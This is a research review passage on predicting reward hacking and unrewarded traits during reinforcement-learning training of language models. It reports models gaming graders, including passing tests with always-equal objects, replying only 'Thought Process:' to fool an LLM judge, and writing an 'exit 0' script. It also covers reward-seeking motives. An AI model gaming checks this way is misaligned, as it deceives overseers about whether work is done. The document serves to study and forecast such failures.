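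Whether a hack spreads in this way depends on the model and the set of tasks. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The researchers suspected that hacking on one problem did little to make these models more likely to hack on others.

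Researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 of 26 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3 did so in fewer than 5%.

Qwen3-4B did learn to hack in the experiments by Deng and colleagues, where the same loophole was open on every problem. With 26 kinds of exploit, practice on one problem may have been less useful on the next, which would slow the spread of hacking. A team can get a rough idea of this before training by checking whether a trick that works on one prompt also earns reward on others, although this doesn't show whether the model will learn to apply the trick to those other prompts.

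### What the simulator requires

SimHack requires reference runs from the same environment, some of which must show how the hack spreads. In the experiments, these runs could use a smaller model and a different recipe, but the target prompts had to come from the same pool because SimHack learns separate values for each prompt. Scoring candidate outputs requires no training runs, so a team can do it for a new environment or reward. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, instead questioned checkpoints from the run itself about fixed example hacks, which gave about 40 steps' warning of sustained hacking.

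SimHack also needs a detector that can label hacks in every reference run. For the run_tests() loophole, the detector checks whether the model's tests accept a placeholder solution that returns 0, reject a known correct solution, or are weaker than the real tests. If any of these is true, the output counts as a hack, even when the program is correct. The predicted onset is the step at which half of the outputs count as hacks under this definition.

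A hack that the detector does not recognise is counted as "other" or, if the program also passes the real tests, as a correct solution. SimHack cannot predict the onset of such a hack separately, however quickly it spreads. It also cannot separately predict the onset of a trick that the larger model can discover but the smaller one never produced in the reference runs.

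## Controlled experiments: traits that spread although the reward does not score them

Suppose a reward gives 1 for a correct multiple-choice answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each prompt includes a user's guess. A model can work out the answer or copy the guess. When the guess is right, both outputs earn 1, so comparing their scores gives no reason to expect either habit to spread. Training may still make copying far more common, depending on how often the copied answers are right across all the prompts.

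Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) study such changes in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. A trait is any property of an output that a researcher can score, such as agreement with the user. It "hitchhikes" if training makes it more or less common although the reward does not target it. They compare this to an experiment by the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

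### The Price equation

Let P(y) be the probability of an output y before a training update and P′(y) its probability afterwards. The ratio ω(y) = P′(y)/P(y) shows how much the update reweights that output. Let s(y) be the output's trait score, for example 1 if it follows the hint and 0 if it does not. The average trait score is Σ P(y)s(y) before the update and Σ P′(y)s(y) afterwards, which equals Σ P(y)ω(y)s(y). Writing E for an average over the old policy's outputs, the change is

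E[ωs] − E[s].

The new probabilities add up to 1, so E[ω] = 1, and multiplying the second term by E[ω] changes nothing. The change in the trait's average is therefore

E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the trait and the reweighting. This is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. The full version adds a second term, E[ωΔs], for changes in the trait score of an individual output. That term is zero for any trait that one can read off the text, because a given text still follows the hint after the model changes.

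The equation holds for any training algorithm, but it does not mention the reward. To bring in the reward, one has to assume an update rule. Suppose that an update multiplies each output's probability by 1 + η(r − R), where r is the output's reward, R is the average reward and η is a small step size. This is the natural gradient in small steps. The trait's average then changes by η Cov(r, s). If a share p of the outputs have the trait, and outputs with and without it earn r₁ and r₀ on average,

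Cov(r, s) = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 whether or not it follows a hint. Half of the outputs follow the hint, and they are correct 75% of the time, while the others are correct 40% of the time. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.35 = +0.0875, so an update with η = 0.1 raises the share of outputs that follow the hint from 50% to about 50.9%. If the hints are worse and outputs that follow them are correct only 10% of the time, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.30) = −0.075, and the share falls to about 49.3%.

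A team can estimate this covariance from scored samples, as long as it calculates it within each prompt before averaging.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality score determined each answer's chance of reward. The trait did not affect reward, but the researchers varied how common it was among high-quality answers. With identical rewards, the trait spread when it was more common in high-quality answers and declined when it was more common in low-quality ones.

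### Models that learned to follow wrong hints

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic questions with four options, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control condition, each prompt quoted somebody's guess at the answer. The guesses were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each condition had three seeds and 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question.

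A model that picks the hinted option might have picked it without the hint. To separate copying from coincidence, the researchers presented each of 512 test questions with two different wrong hints. They measured how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, then subtracted how often it chose that option when the hint suggested another. The score is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

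Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, changing the hint had almost no effect on the answers by the end of training.

Average rewards offer a simple explanation. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess. Copying a hint that is right half the time earns more reward on average if the model's own answers are right less often than that. This is likely for such a small model, especially because the 16-token answer limit left no room to write out the calculation. A stronger model with room to work might solve nearly every question itself, and the same hints and reward would then select against copying.

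The grader made no mistakes in this experiment. It gave 0 to every answer that copied a wrong hint, so a team that scored candidate outputs only on prompts with wrong hints would have ranked copying last and predicted that it would decline. Copying spread because the training prompts also included right hints. A candidate set therefore needs the same mix of prompts as training, even if the team cares about only one kind.

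Soubki and colleagues suggest, but did not test, subtracting a penalty from the reward of outputs that show an unwanted trait. In the worked example with the better hints, a penalty of 0.35 would exactly cancel the selection for following the hints. It would also reduce the reward for a correct answer that happened to agree with a correct hint.

### What a forecast would have to assume

At the end of training, the Price estimates differed from the measured changes by less than 0.033 in every condition, averaged over seeds. But these estimates are not forecasts, because calculating ω required the updated model. The researchers took answers from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) and looked up their probabilities under the next. Because the equation is an identity, a close match mainly shows that they sampled enough answers. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation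 as an accounting method and say that a forecast would require a "closure", an assumption that links later covariances to quantities already known.

The simplest way to predict many updates ahead would be to assume the update rule above and hold both success rates fixed. In the first worked example, with η = 0.1, the share of outputs that follow hints would then rise from 50% to 90% in about 63 updates. But the success rates are unlikely to stay fixed. If the model's own attempts improved from 40% to 95% correct while half of its outputs still followed hints, the covariance would become 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.95) = −0.05 and hint-following would decline. The model needs practice to improve its own attempts, however, and it gets less practice as hint-following spreads. In Bottman and Oblomkov's models, better refutations competed with more frequent bluffing in a similar way.

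A second experiment by Soubki and colleagues gives some evidence that measurements from before training can at least predict whether a trait will increase or decrease. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, on Qwen3.5-2B-Base. From the starting policy's answers to grade-school maths problems, they picked five features whose activity correlated with correct answers, five that correlated with wrong answers and, as controls, five with almost no relation to correctness. Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, while the controls stayed near their starting levels overall.

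The starting correlations did not predict how much each feature would change. Most of the change happened by about the fifth update, although accuracy kept improving. The researchers calculated the correlations across different questions, so some features may have correlated with easy questions rather than better answers.

Gupta and Joshi describe a more quantitative result for traits that a faulty grader does reward. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained a trigger. Accuracy fell more when the product of the trigger's starting frequency and its advantage was larger. For a trait that outputs either have or lack, this product is the covariance between trait and reward. With the word "python" as the trigger, accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. The model did not learn to exploit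 a trigger that worked only half the time, because its advantage was too small.

Another possible approach is to extrapolate from the start of a training run. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most important part of the change in a model's parameters develops almost linearly during training. In tests covering 13 models and 10 algorithms, Cai and colleagues extrapolated the final update from a short early stretch and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. This would avoid much of the training needed to find out what a reward teaches, but the team would still have to begin the run. The reasoning results also do not show whether the extrapolated model has the same unrewarded traits as a fully trained one.

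### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that GRPO with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong answer key raised it by 24.6 points. The simple update rule predicts no gain from random rewards, except by chance, because a random reward has no covariance with any trait.

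The model also came to use code more often. Before training, it wrote code as part of its reasoning in about 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. After training on uninformative rewards, which did not score the use of code itself, it did so in more than 90%. The newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, from Interconnects, points out that the use of code and accuracy rose together during training.

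*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, the cap that GRPO places on each update. With a typical cap of 20%, training stops raising the probability of a sampled token once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and stops lowering it at 0.8 times. For a token with a probability of 90%, these limits are 108% and 72%. The probability can never reach 108%, so clipping blocks some of the decreases but none of the increases. Random rewards push in both directions equally often, so the token becomes more likely on balance. A token with a probability of 10% can reach both of its limits, 12% and 8%, so it gets no such advantage. On this account, the training method strengthens habits that are already common, whatever the reward. If the habit is useful, as code seems to be for Qwen, scores improve. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

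Other researchers dispute this explanation or the size of the effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews the competing accounts. One is that Qwen's training data contained the test problems, so random rewards merely reinforced memorised solutions. Another is that the gains came from details of the algorithm and the evaluation. In the experiments supporting that account, random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

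Chandak, Goel and Prabhu challenged the baseline scores in several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argued that before a paper claims better reasoning, its trained model should at least beat the untrained model given an ordinary prompt that asks for step-by-step work or includes worked examples. A follow-up by the original team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports this objection. It found that a meaningless prompt, without any training, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Much of the gain from training may therefore have been ability that the model already had but did not show with the default prompt. This weakens the result as evidence of better reasoning, but the model still came to use code more often without being rewarded for it.

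The effect also depends on the set-up. Gupta and Joshi report that with a different algorithm, PPO, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Reversing them on half of the questions removed the overall link between reward and correctness, and the model did not learn.

Ranking outputs by reward will not reveal whether clipping or another part of the training recipe favours common habits. Short training runs with random rewards could reveal this, because if a trait spreads consistently across several seeds, something other than the reward must be causing the spread. The team would have to repeat the test for each starting policy, because Qwen and Llama behaved so differently.

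Several seeds are necessary because traits can also spread by accident. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B for 600 steps on questions that were mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. Zhong ran 60 seeds, 30 with each of two wordings of the rating question, all with the same prompts in the same order. One model professed love for the universe, another became a Party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated words or praised their own answers as complete drafts worth full marks.

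Scores collected before training would have done little to predict the outcome. In 248 tests with one of the wordings, the untrained model gave a single number only 71 times, and 42 of those were 9s, so its ratings barely separated one answer from another. The grader was also the same model as the policy, so it changed during training. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of the design choices. A forecaster could reasonably have predicted that odd personas would appear, but not which one a given seed would produce.

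### Motives that earn the same reward

Two models can also write the same program for different reasons. One may be trying to do what the user asked, while the other is working out what the grader will check. If their programs match on every training prompt, any reward that depends only on the program will score them equally. They may still behave differently after training, for instance when the second model concludes that nobody will check its work.

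Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the word "motivation" for a description that helps to predict a model's decisions, without claiming that the model contains anything resembling a motive. In its behavioural selection model, how far a pattern of reasoning spreads depends on how likely it was at the start and how much it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Its *Fitness-Seekers* argues that seeking reward is only one of several motives that would earn the maximum reward. Knowing which outputs score highest does not rule out any of these motives.

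Different motives sometimes lead to different outputs during training, and small differences in success would give one motive an advantage. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win in a single environment if it starts with a higher success rate than ordinary methods and those methods do not improve too quickly. It can also win from an equal start if it improves much faster with practice.

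Before training, a team could estimate the initial difference in success by separating the starting policy's outputs whose reasoning mentions the grader from the rest and comparing the two groups' rewards. This would require enough outputs that mention the grader in their reasoning, and it would miss any motive the model does not write down. The speed of improvement is harder to estimate because a fixed set of outputs does not show it.

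How well a motive carries over between tasks also matters. In the toy model, more varied training favours reward-seeking more strongly, provided that reward-seeking succeeds more often on average than ordinary methods and carries over at least as well. The model's author presents this as a hypothesis. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common. The framework is meant to let researchers test such arguments quantitatively, and the team checked it on several training pipelines.

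A simplified calculation shows why a variety of environments could favour a general strategy. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, divided equally among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment benefits only from the updates there, while a general strategy is assumed to also get half the benefit of every update elsewhere.

| Environments | Updates that help a local trick | Equivalent updates for a general strategy | Ratio |
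|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 550 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 505 | 50.5 |

Going from one environment to 100 roughly halves the general strategy's practice but cuts each local trick's practice to a hundredth. The general strategy could be reward-seeking, but careful arithmetic or honest attention to the user's request could benefit in the same way.

Variety also does not always produce a single general strategy. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* describes two other outcomes of training that alternates between objectives. The model may learn a separate policy for each kind of environment, or it may keep replacing one strategy with another. The outcome depends on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to reuse the same internal mechanisms.

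*Physics of RL* also assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary methods does not make reward-seeking more effective, an assumption its author considers unrealistic. A reader of the post objected that the model leaves out the effort spent reasoning about reward. If reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill in every environment, the reader argued, a policy might do better to develop that skill directly.

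A motive also has to appear in the policy's samples before training can favour it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should therefore pay attention to which motives a model tries out, as well as to the reward. *Physics of RL* proposes an experiment in which small models are fine-tuned to reason about reward at different starting frequencies, then trained on one environment or on many. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking should be able to take over from a lower starting frequency when there are more environments.

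## Estimating the frequency of behaviours too rare to sample

A small sample can easily miss a hack that is likely to appear in a full training run. If a hack appears once in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it. The runs by Deng and colleagues averaged about 59,000 outputs. Even if training never made the hack more common, a run of that length would be expected to produce it about six times, with only a 0.3% chance of never producing it.

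### What zero hits can show

When n samples contain no hacks, the usual upper limit on the true rate p is the value at which this would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. Finding no hacks in 1,000 samples is therefore consistent with a rate as high as 0.3%, or about 177 hacks in a run of 59,000 outputs. In Prime Intellect's experiment, a planted word that started at about this frequency appeared in half of the outputs after 45 steps.

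By the same rule, a team needs 3N samples without a hack to show with 95% confidence that a run of N outputs would produce fewer than one hack on average. A single hack will rarely be enough to change a policy, so a team might be able to allow more hacks and take fewer samples, but nobody knows how many hacks are safe for a new task.

The medical guide also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects. For hacks, the limit covers only those that the team's detector recognises, and it is an average over prompts. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem for SimHack, but a problem with no hacks among its samples could still have a hacking rate of 0.3%. SimHack cannot start from a rate of zero, because the logarithm of zero odds is undefined, so the researchers replaced zero rates with an assumed small positive number.

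### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by drawing samples from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the event is more common. To correct for the difference, each sampled hack y counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1, where p(y) is its probability under the policy and q(y) is its probability under the proposal. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples.

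Suppose a policy begins its reasoning with a remark about the grader once in 100,000 outputs, and a fifth of those outputs go on to hack, which gives two such hacks per million outputs. Another model writes the same opening half of the time. If the policy completes 100 openings from that model, about 50 will mention the grader and 10 will end in a hack. Each hack gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is 10 × 0.00002/100, or two in a million, which matches the true rate. Direct sampling would need about half a million outputs to find one such hack.

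Now suppose that the policy also hacks once in 10,000 outputs after an ordinary opening, and that the other model writes ordinary openings only once in 1,000 samples. The true rate is now about 102 in a million. But the other model's openings lead to a hack of this kind only once in 10 million samples, so a test of any practical size will almost certainly still give an estimate of about two in a million, which is about fifty times too low. The method remains unbiased, meaning that the average over endless repetitions is right, because the rare sample with such a hack would have a weight of about 1,000.

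Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions an accurate estimate takes about exp(D) samples, where D is the KL divergence of the proposal from the distribution of interest. In the example, the distribution of interest is the policy's own hacking outputs, and the rule gives about 7 million samples for the proposal, compared with about 10,000 for direct sampling. A proposal aimed at the wrong kind of hack can therefore be much worse than direct sampling. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, warn of the same danger in simulations of systems driven by random noise. The standard method there aims samples at the single most likely way for the event to happen. If that way does not dominate, the estimate can vary more than one from direct sampling, and it is hard to check whether it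 dominates when there are many random inputs.

Importance sampling can work on language models if the proposal stays close to the policy. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The researchers built the proposal by shifting the model's internal activations towards compliance. They could keep it close to the original model by mixing the two models' token probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. The importance-sampling estimates agreed with direct estimates that used 10 to 20 times as many samples.

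This comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest cases. The models also answered without reasoning first. Small changes to a prompt had large effects. Rewording one request raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand, so a hacking rate measured on one version of a task may not apply to another.

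### Reasoning openings from a donor model

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) had already used importance sampling to find inputs that lead a model to one particular token. A reward hack is a whole program, often with a long stretch of reasoning before it, and there are many ways to write both. In 2026 EleutherAI tried to reach such hacks through the opening words of the reasoning. The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B, the "subject", on some kinds of coding exploit and followed how often it used other kinds. Its method, reasoning interpolation, has four steps:

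1. Fine-tune a copy of the subject, called the donor, on problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between.
2. Have the donor solve the problems with reasoning. It still exploited about 34% of them, and its reasoning usually showed that it intended to.
3. Give the subject the first few words of this reasoning and let it write the rest.
4. Weight each resulting hack by the probability of the opening under the subject, divided by its probability under the donor.

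Because the fine-tuning does not train the donor's reasoning directly, the donor should still reason much as the subject does, and the subject should have a reasonable chance of producing the same openings itself. EleutherAI also measured the actual hacking rate by sampling the subject up to 64 times per problem without supplying an opening.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hacks per million outputs | Measured hacks per million outputs |
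|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 76 | 1,400,000 | 350,000 |
| 228 | 1,100,000 | 610,000 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. If the estimate at checkpoint 1 were right, a run of 59,000 outputs would have about a 1 in 5,600 chance of containing any hacks. At the measured rate, the same run would be expected to contain 17, although that rate is based on only two hacks in about 10,000 attempts. Later estimates were much closer, but by then direct sampling could easily find hacks, and some of them exceeded a million hacks per million outputs, which is impossible.

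The early estimates were also erratic. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. Each early estimate typically depended on one to ten successful hacks with very different weights. For four exploit types that the subject did not use until checkpoint 25, the first estimate that EleutherAI could check was only 18% too low. Nobody can check the earlier estimates for those types, because there were no hacks to compare them with.

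### Predicting which exploits will emerge

An estimate that is far too low may still rise in the cases where hacking later emerges. EleutherAI tested this by fitting a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and using its slope to predict whether the subject would later use an exploit type in more than 10% of outputs. The table compares openings from three sources and a simpler method that tracks the probability the subject assigns to ready-made exploits. AUC is the chance that a case where hacking emerged gets a higher score than one where it did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

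| Source | Typical probability of a five-word opening | Openings that led to a hack | AUC, first cutoff | AUC, second cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor made from the subject | 1 in 7 million | 4.1% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Donor from another model family (Qwen3 8B) | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.8% | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Claude, prompted to write exploit reasoning | 1 in 3 trillion | 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Ready-made exploits, no reasoning | – | – | 0.50 | 0.45 |

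The first cutoff came at about checkpoint 5 and the second at about checkpoint 13. The probabilities and hacking rates are for the subject at checkpoint 1.

Claude had seen each problem and an example of a successful exploit, so its reasoning was relevant to both. But the subject was very unlikely to write these openings itself, and when it was given one, it hardly ever went on to hack. For both reasons, hacks written by a more capable model are weak evidence of what a particular policy will learn. A team can check for both problems before training by computing the opening's probability under the starting policy and having that policy complete it several times.

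The gap between the two donors is harder to interpret. Qwen's reasoning rarely mentioned an exploit until at least halfway through, so EleutherAI cut everything before the first mention and used what followed as the opening. Text that starts mid-argument would look unnatural as an opening whichever model wrote it.

The perfect AUC comes from an easy test with only 16 cases. Hacking emerged in six of them and not in the other ten. Eight of those ten came from control models that EleutherAI had trained on ordinary or "misaligned" benchmark data, which contained no exploits. The task was therefore mostly to tell a model trained on exploits from models trained on something else, and a team would already know which was which. Only the remaining two cases were exploit types that did not emerge in the exploit-trained model, and a real forecast has to get cases like these right.

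EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, partly because it gave much more predictable learning curves. Fine-tuning supplies exploits at a steady rate, whether or not the model would ever have written one. In reinforcement learning, the policy has to produce the first hack itself, and honest solutions compete with it. The donor had also been trained on the exploits being tested, so the method offers no obvious way to predict an exploit that nobody has listed. Because the method relies on a slope between checkpoints, it can give a warning early in a run but can't make a forecast before the run starts.

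### Hacks that begin by accident

The main reason for the early underestimates seems to be that the donor's openings led to the wrong kind of hack. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the subject's own hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass":

| Checkpoint | Hacks examined | No such word in the reasoning | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
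| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

Most early hacks followed reasoning that looked harmless, but the donor's openings usually steered the subject towards a deliberate exploit from the start. These openings had the same defect as the remarks about the grader in the worked example, and the estimate missed the ordinary openings that produced most of the hacks.

A keyword search can miss an intention that the model expresses in other words, and the four hacks at checkpoint 6 are a very small sample. The problems may also have encouraged accidental hacks. Each problem contained a hint about its loophole, and EleutherAI had tried to make such hints look like specifications, logs or error messages, so a model could follow one without intending to cheat. In the group's earlier reinforcement learning runs, many apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts that passed weak tests.

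Beigi and colleagues saw a similar change in a model during reinforcement learning. One of its hacks was to return an object that evaluates as equal to anything, so that every test comparing it with the right answer passes. At step 40, the model described this in its reasoning as a way to make sure the result matched the target. By step 140, it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. Across a fixed set of example hacks, the share that the model defended as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200.

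A candidate set of only blatant cheating can therefore miss how hacking starts. It should also include sincere but faulty attempts that happen to earn full reward. These are easy to collect by sampling the starting policy and keeping the outputs that pass the training grader but fail a stricter one.

### Extrapolating from the most likely cases

Another way to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs is to measure it where it is least rare and extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for prompts. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the share of the prompt's outputs that show a given behaviour, and uses the values for a few hundred prompts to forecast the highest value among many thousands.

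Their method relies on a pattern in the upper tail. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches, then −log₁₀ Q(n) shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the top prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top prompt in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, then −log₁₀ Q(n) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases in n take it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the top prompt in 100,000 should show the behaviour in about 1.7% of its outputs. The researchers fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in each test set.

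Forecasts about misuse that used 900 prompts to predict the highest value among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over a wider range of prompt numbers, the figure was 72%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give false reassurance. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the prompts.

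Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing dangerous instructions, which can be calculated without sampling. Angell and colleagues point out that this is only a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 outputs per prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

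Jones and colleagues did not train a model on the behaviour, but a training set is also a large collection of prompts, and the most susceptible ones may matter most. If one prompt in 1,000 has a hacking rate of 10% and the rest have none, the average rate is 1 in 10,000, yet a group of 16 outputs for that prompt has an 81% chance of containing a hack. A team could use the researchers' method to estimate how susceptible the worst prompts in a large pool are before sampling them all. The forecast holds only if the tested prompts come from the same distribution as the rest, and the researchers did not extrapolate over more than three orders of magnitude. It also assumes a fixed policy, so it can describe the start of training but not what happens after updates begin.

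Extrapolating to more attempts at the same prompts raises a different difficulty. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to predict pass@k for many attempts from a small number of samples. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that the samples alone are not enough. With one output per prompt, for example, a team cannot tell whether hacks are spread evenly over the prompts or come from a few that always produce them, although pass@k would be very different in the two cases. Two outputs per prompt would distinguish these cases, but not all others. In general, however many prompts the team tests, n outputs per prompt determine only the averages across prompts of the hack rate, its square and so on up to its nth power. Any prediction that needs more than these averages depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of rates.

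### Asking the model about known hacks

Beigi and colleagues also used a fixed set of example hacks, but they tracked how the model's answers to questions about each example changed during a run, while the example's reward stayed the same. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete test suite that left three loopholes. At each checkpoint they asked the model whether an example solved the task, whether a limited grader would accept it, and what would explain any mismatch. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score, short for Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation, is the share of examples for which all three answers got at least 4.

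Good answers about correctness became common at about step 27, those about the grader at step 47, and those about the loophole at step 103. The combined score passed 0.35 near step 124, and hacking settled above 25% near step 164. The score was most useful while hacking was still rare. Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5%, the rate twenty steps later was 37% for those with high scores and 5% for those with low scores.

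The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and report that nearby values gave the same order of events. They also knew all three loopholes in advance and built the examples around them, so the score might not have risen for a model that was learning to exploit a fourth.

A high score also seems to measure what a model can do more than what it is about to do. Llama 3 8B Instruct finished training with the highest score of the models compared, 0.82, but its hacking rate was 48%, while the Qwen model reached 65% with a score of 0.78. When Beigi and colleagues switched the Qwen model to a reliable grader at about step 180, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. They restored the faulty tests after 80 steps, and hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps. Reaching that rate had taken 164 steps the first time.

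The forecast therefore has to combine the score with the reward. In other branches of the experiment, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, and 85–91% of the remaining hacks soon used the third. Scoring example hacks under the new tests would have identified that loophole immediately. The model's answers about it improved 12 to 17 steps before hacks that used it became common, which gave some indication of when the change would come.

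## Records of training runs: strategies nobody listed and listed exploits never learned

Beigi and colleagues knew which hacks to score because they had created the loopholes themselves. Developers of ordinary training runs often learn of a loophole only when the model is already using it. For them, a forecast from candidate outputs could miss a strategy that nobody put in the candidate set, or warn of an exploit that the model never learns. Hardly any of the teams below wrote down a forecast before training, so one has to guess what a sensible candidate set would have contained, which is easier in hindsight.

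### Replies that only introduce an answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four outputs per question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each output matched a reference answer. During training, the outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved far from where it started despite a KL penalty. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model replied with just "Thought Process:" to 94% of them, and nearly all its other replies were similar phrases that usually introduce a solution. The judge accepted about 90% of the replies as correct.

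The researchers turned such phrases into test cases only after this. They tried ten minimal replies, including bare punctuation, on a range of judges. On one set of general questions, the judge from the collapsed run accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time and a single blank space 50% of the time. Other judges also accepted such replies, including GPT-4o, which accepted a lone colon up to 35% of the time.

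A reasonable candidate set would have revealed this judge's flaw, because an empty answer is one of the first things to try. The winning phrase would have been harder to guess. Samples from the starting policy might not have helped, since a model that writes "Thought process:" normally goes on to write a solution. The run drew about 120,000 outputs, so it had many more chances to find one that stopped there. A team can easily produce such candidates by cutting ordinary solutions off after the first sentence. Zhao and colleagues did this with 20,000 solutions to train a more robust judge, which accepted almost none of the ten test replies.

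The scores also depended heavily on how the researchers used the judge. On grade-school maths, it accepted the ten replies 88% of the time on average, but never when its prompt left out the question. Asking it to reason first and taking a majority vote lowered the acceptance rate from 51% to 5% on general questions, but raised it to 96% on the maths. A team that tested the right candidates with a slightly different judge prompt could have concluded that the reward was safe.

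### A broken reference program

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the best strategy was to do nothing. An agent had to work out how an existing program behaved and write a replacement in Bash, a command-line scripting language. The grader rewarded a replacement that gave the same results as the original. The original was meant to check whether a software version met a condition, but it was broken and reported success on everything the agent tried, including the claim that version 0.9.0 is at least 1.0.0. The agent detected this, wrote a replacement that only ran "exit 0", the command for reporting success, and received full reward.

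Scoring two obvious candidates would have revealed the fault. An empty Bash script also exits with code 0, so it would probably have passed. A correct version checker would have failed whenever the right answer was "no".

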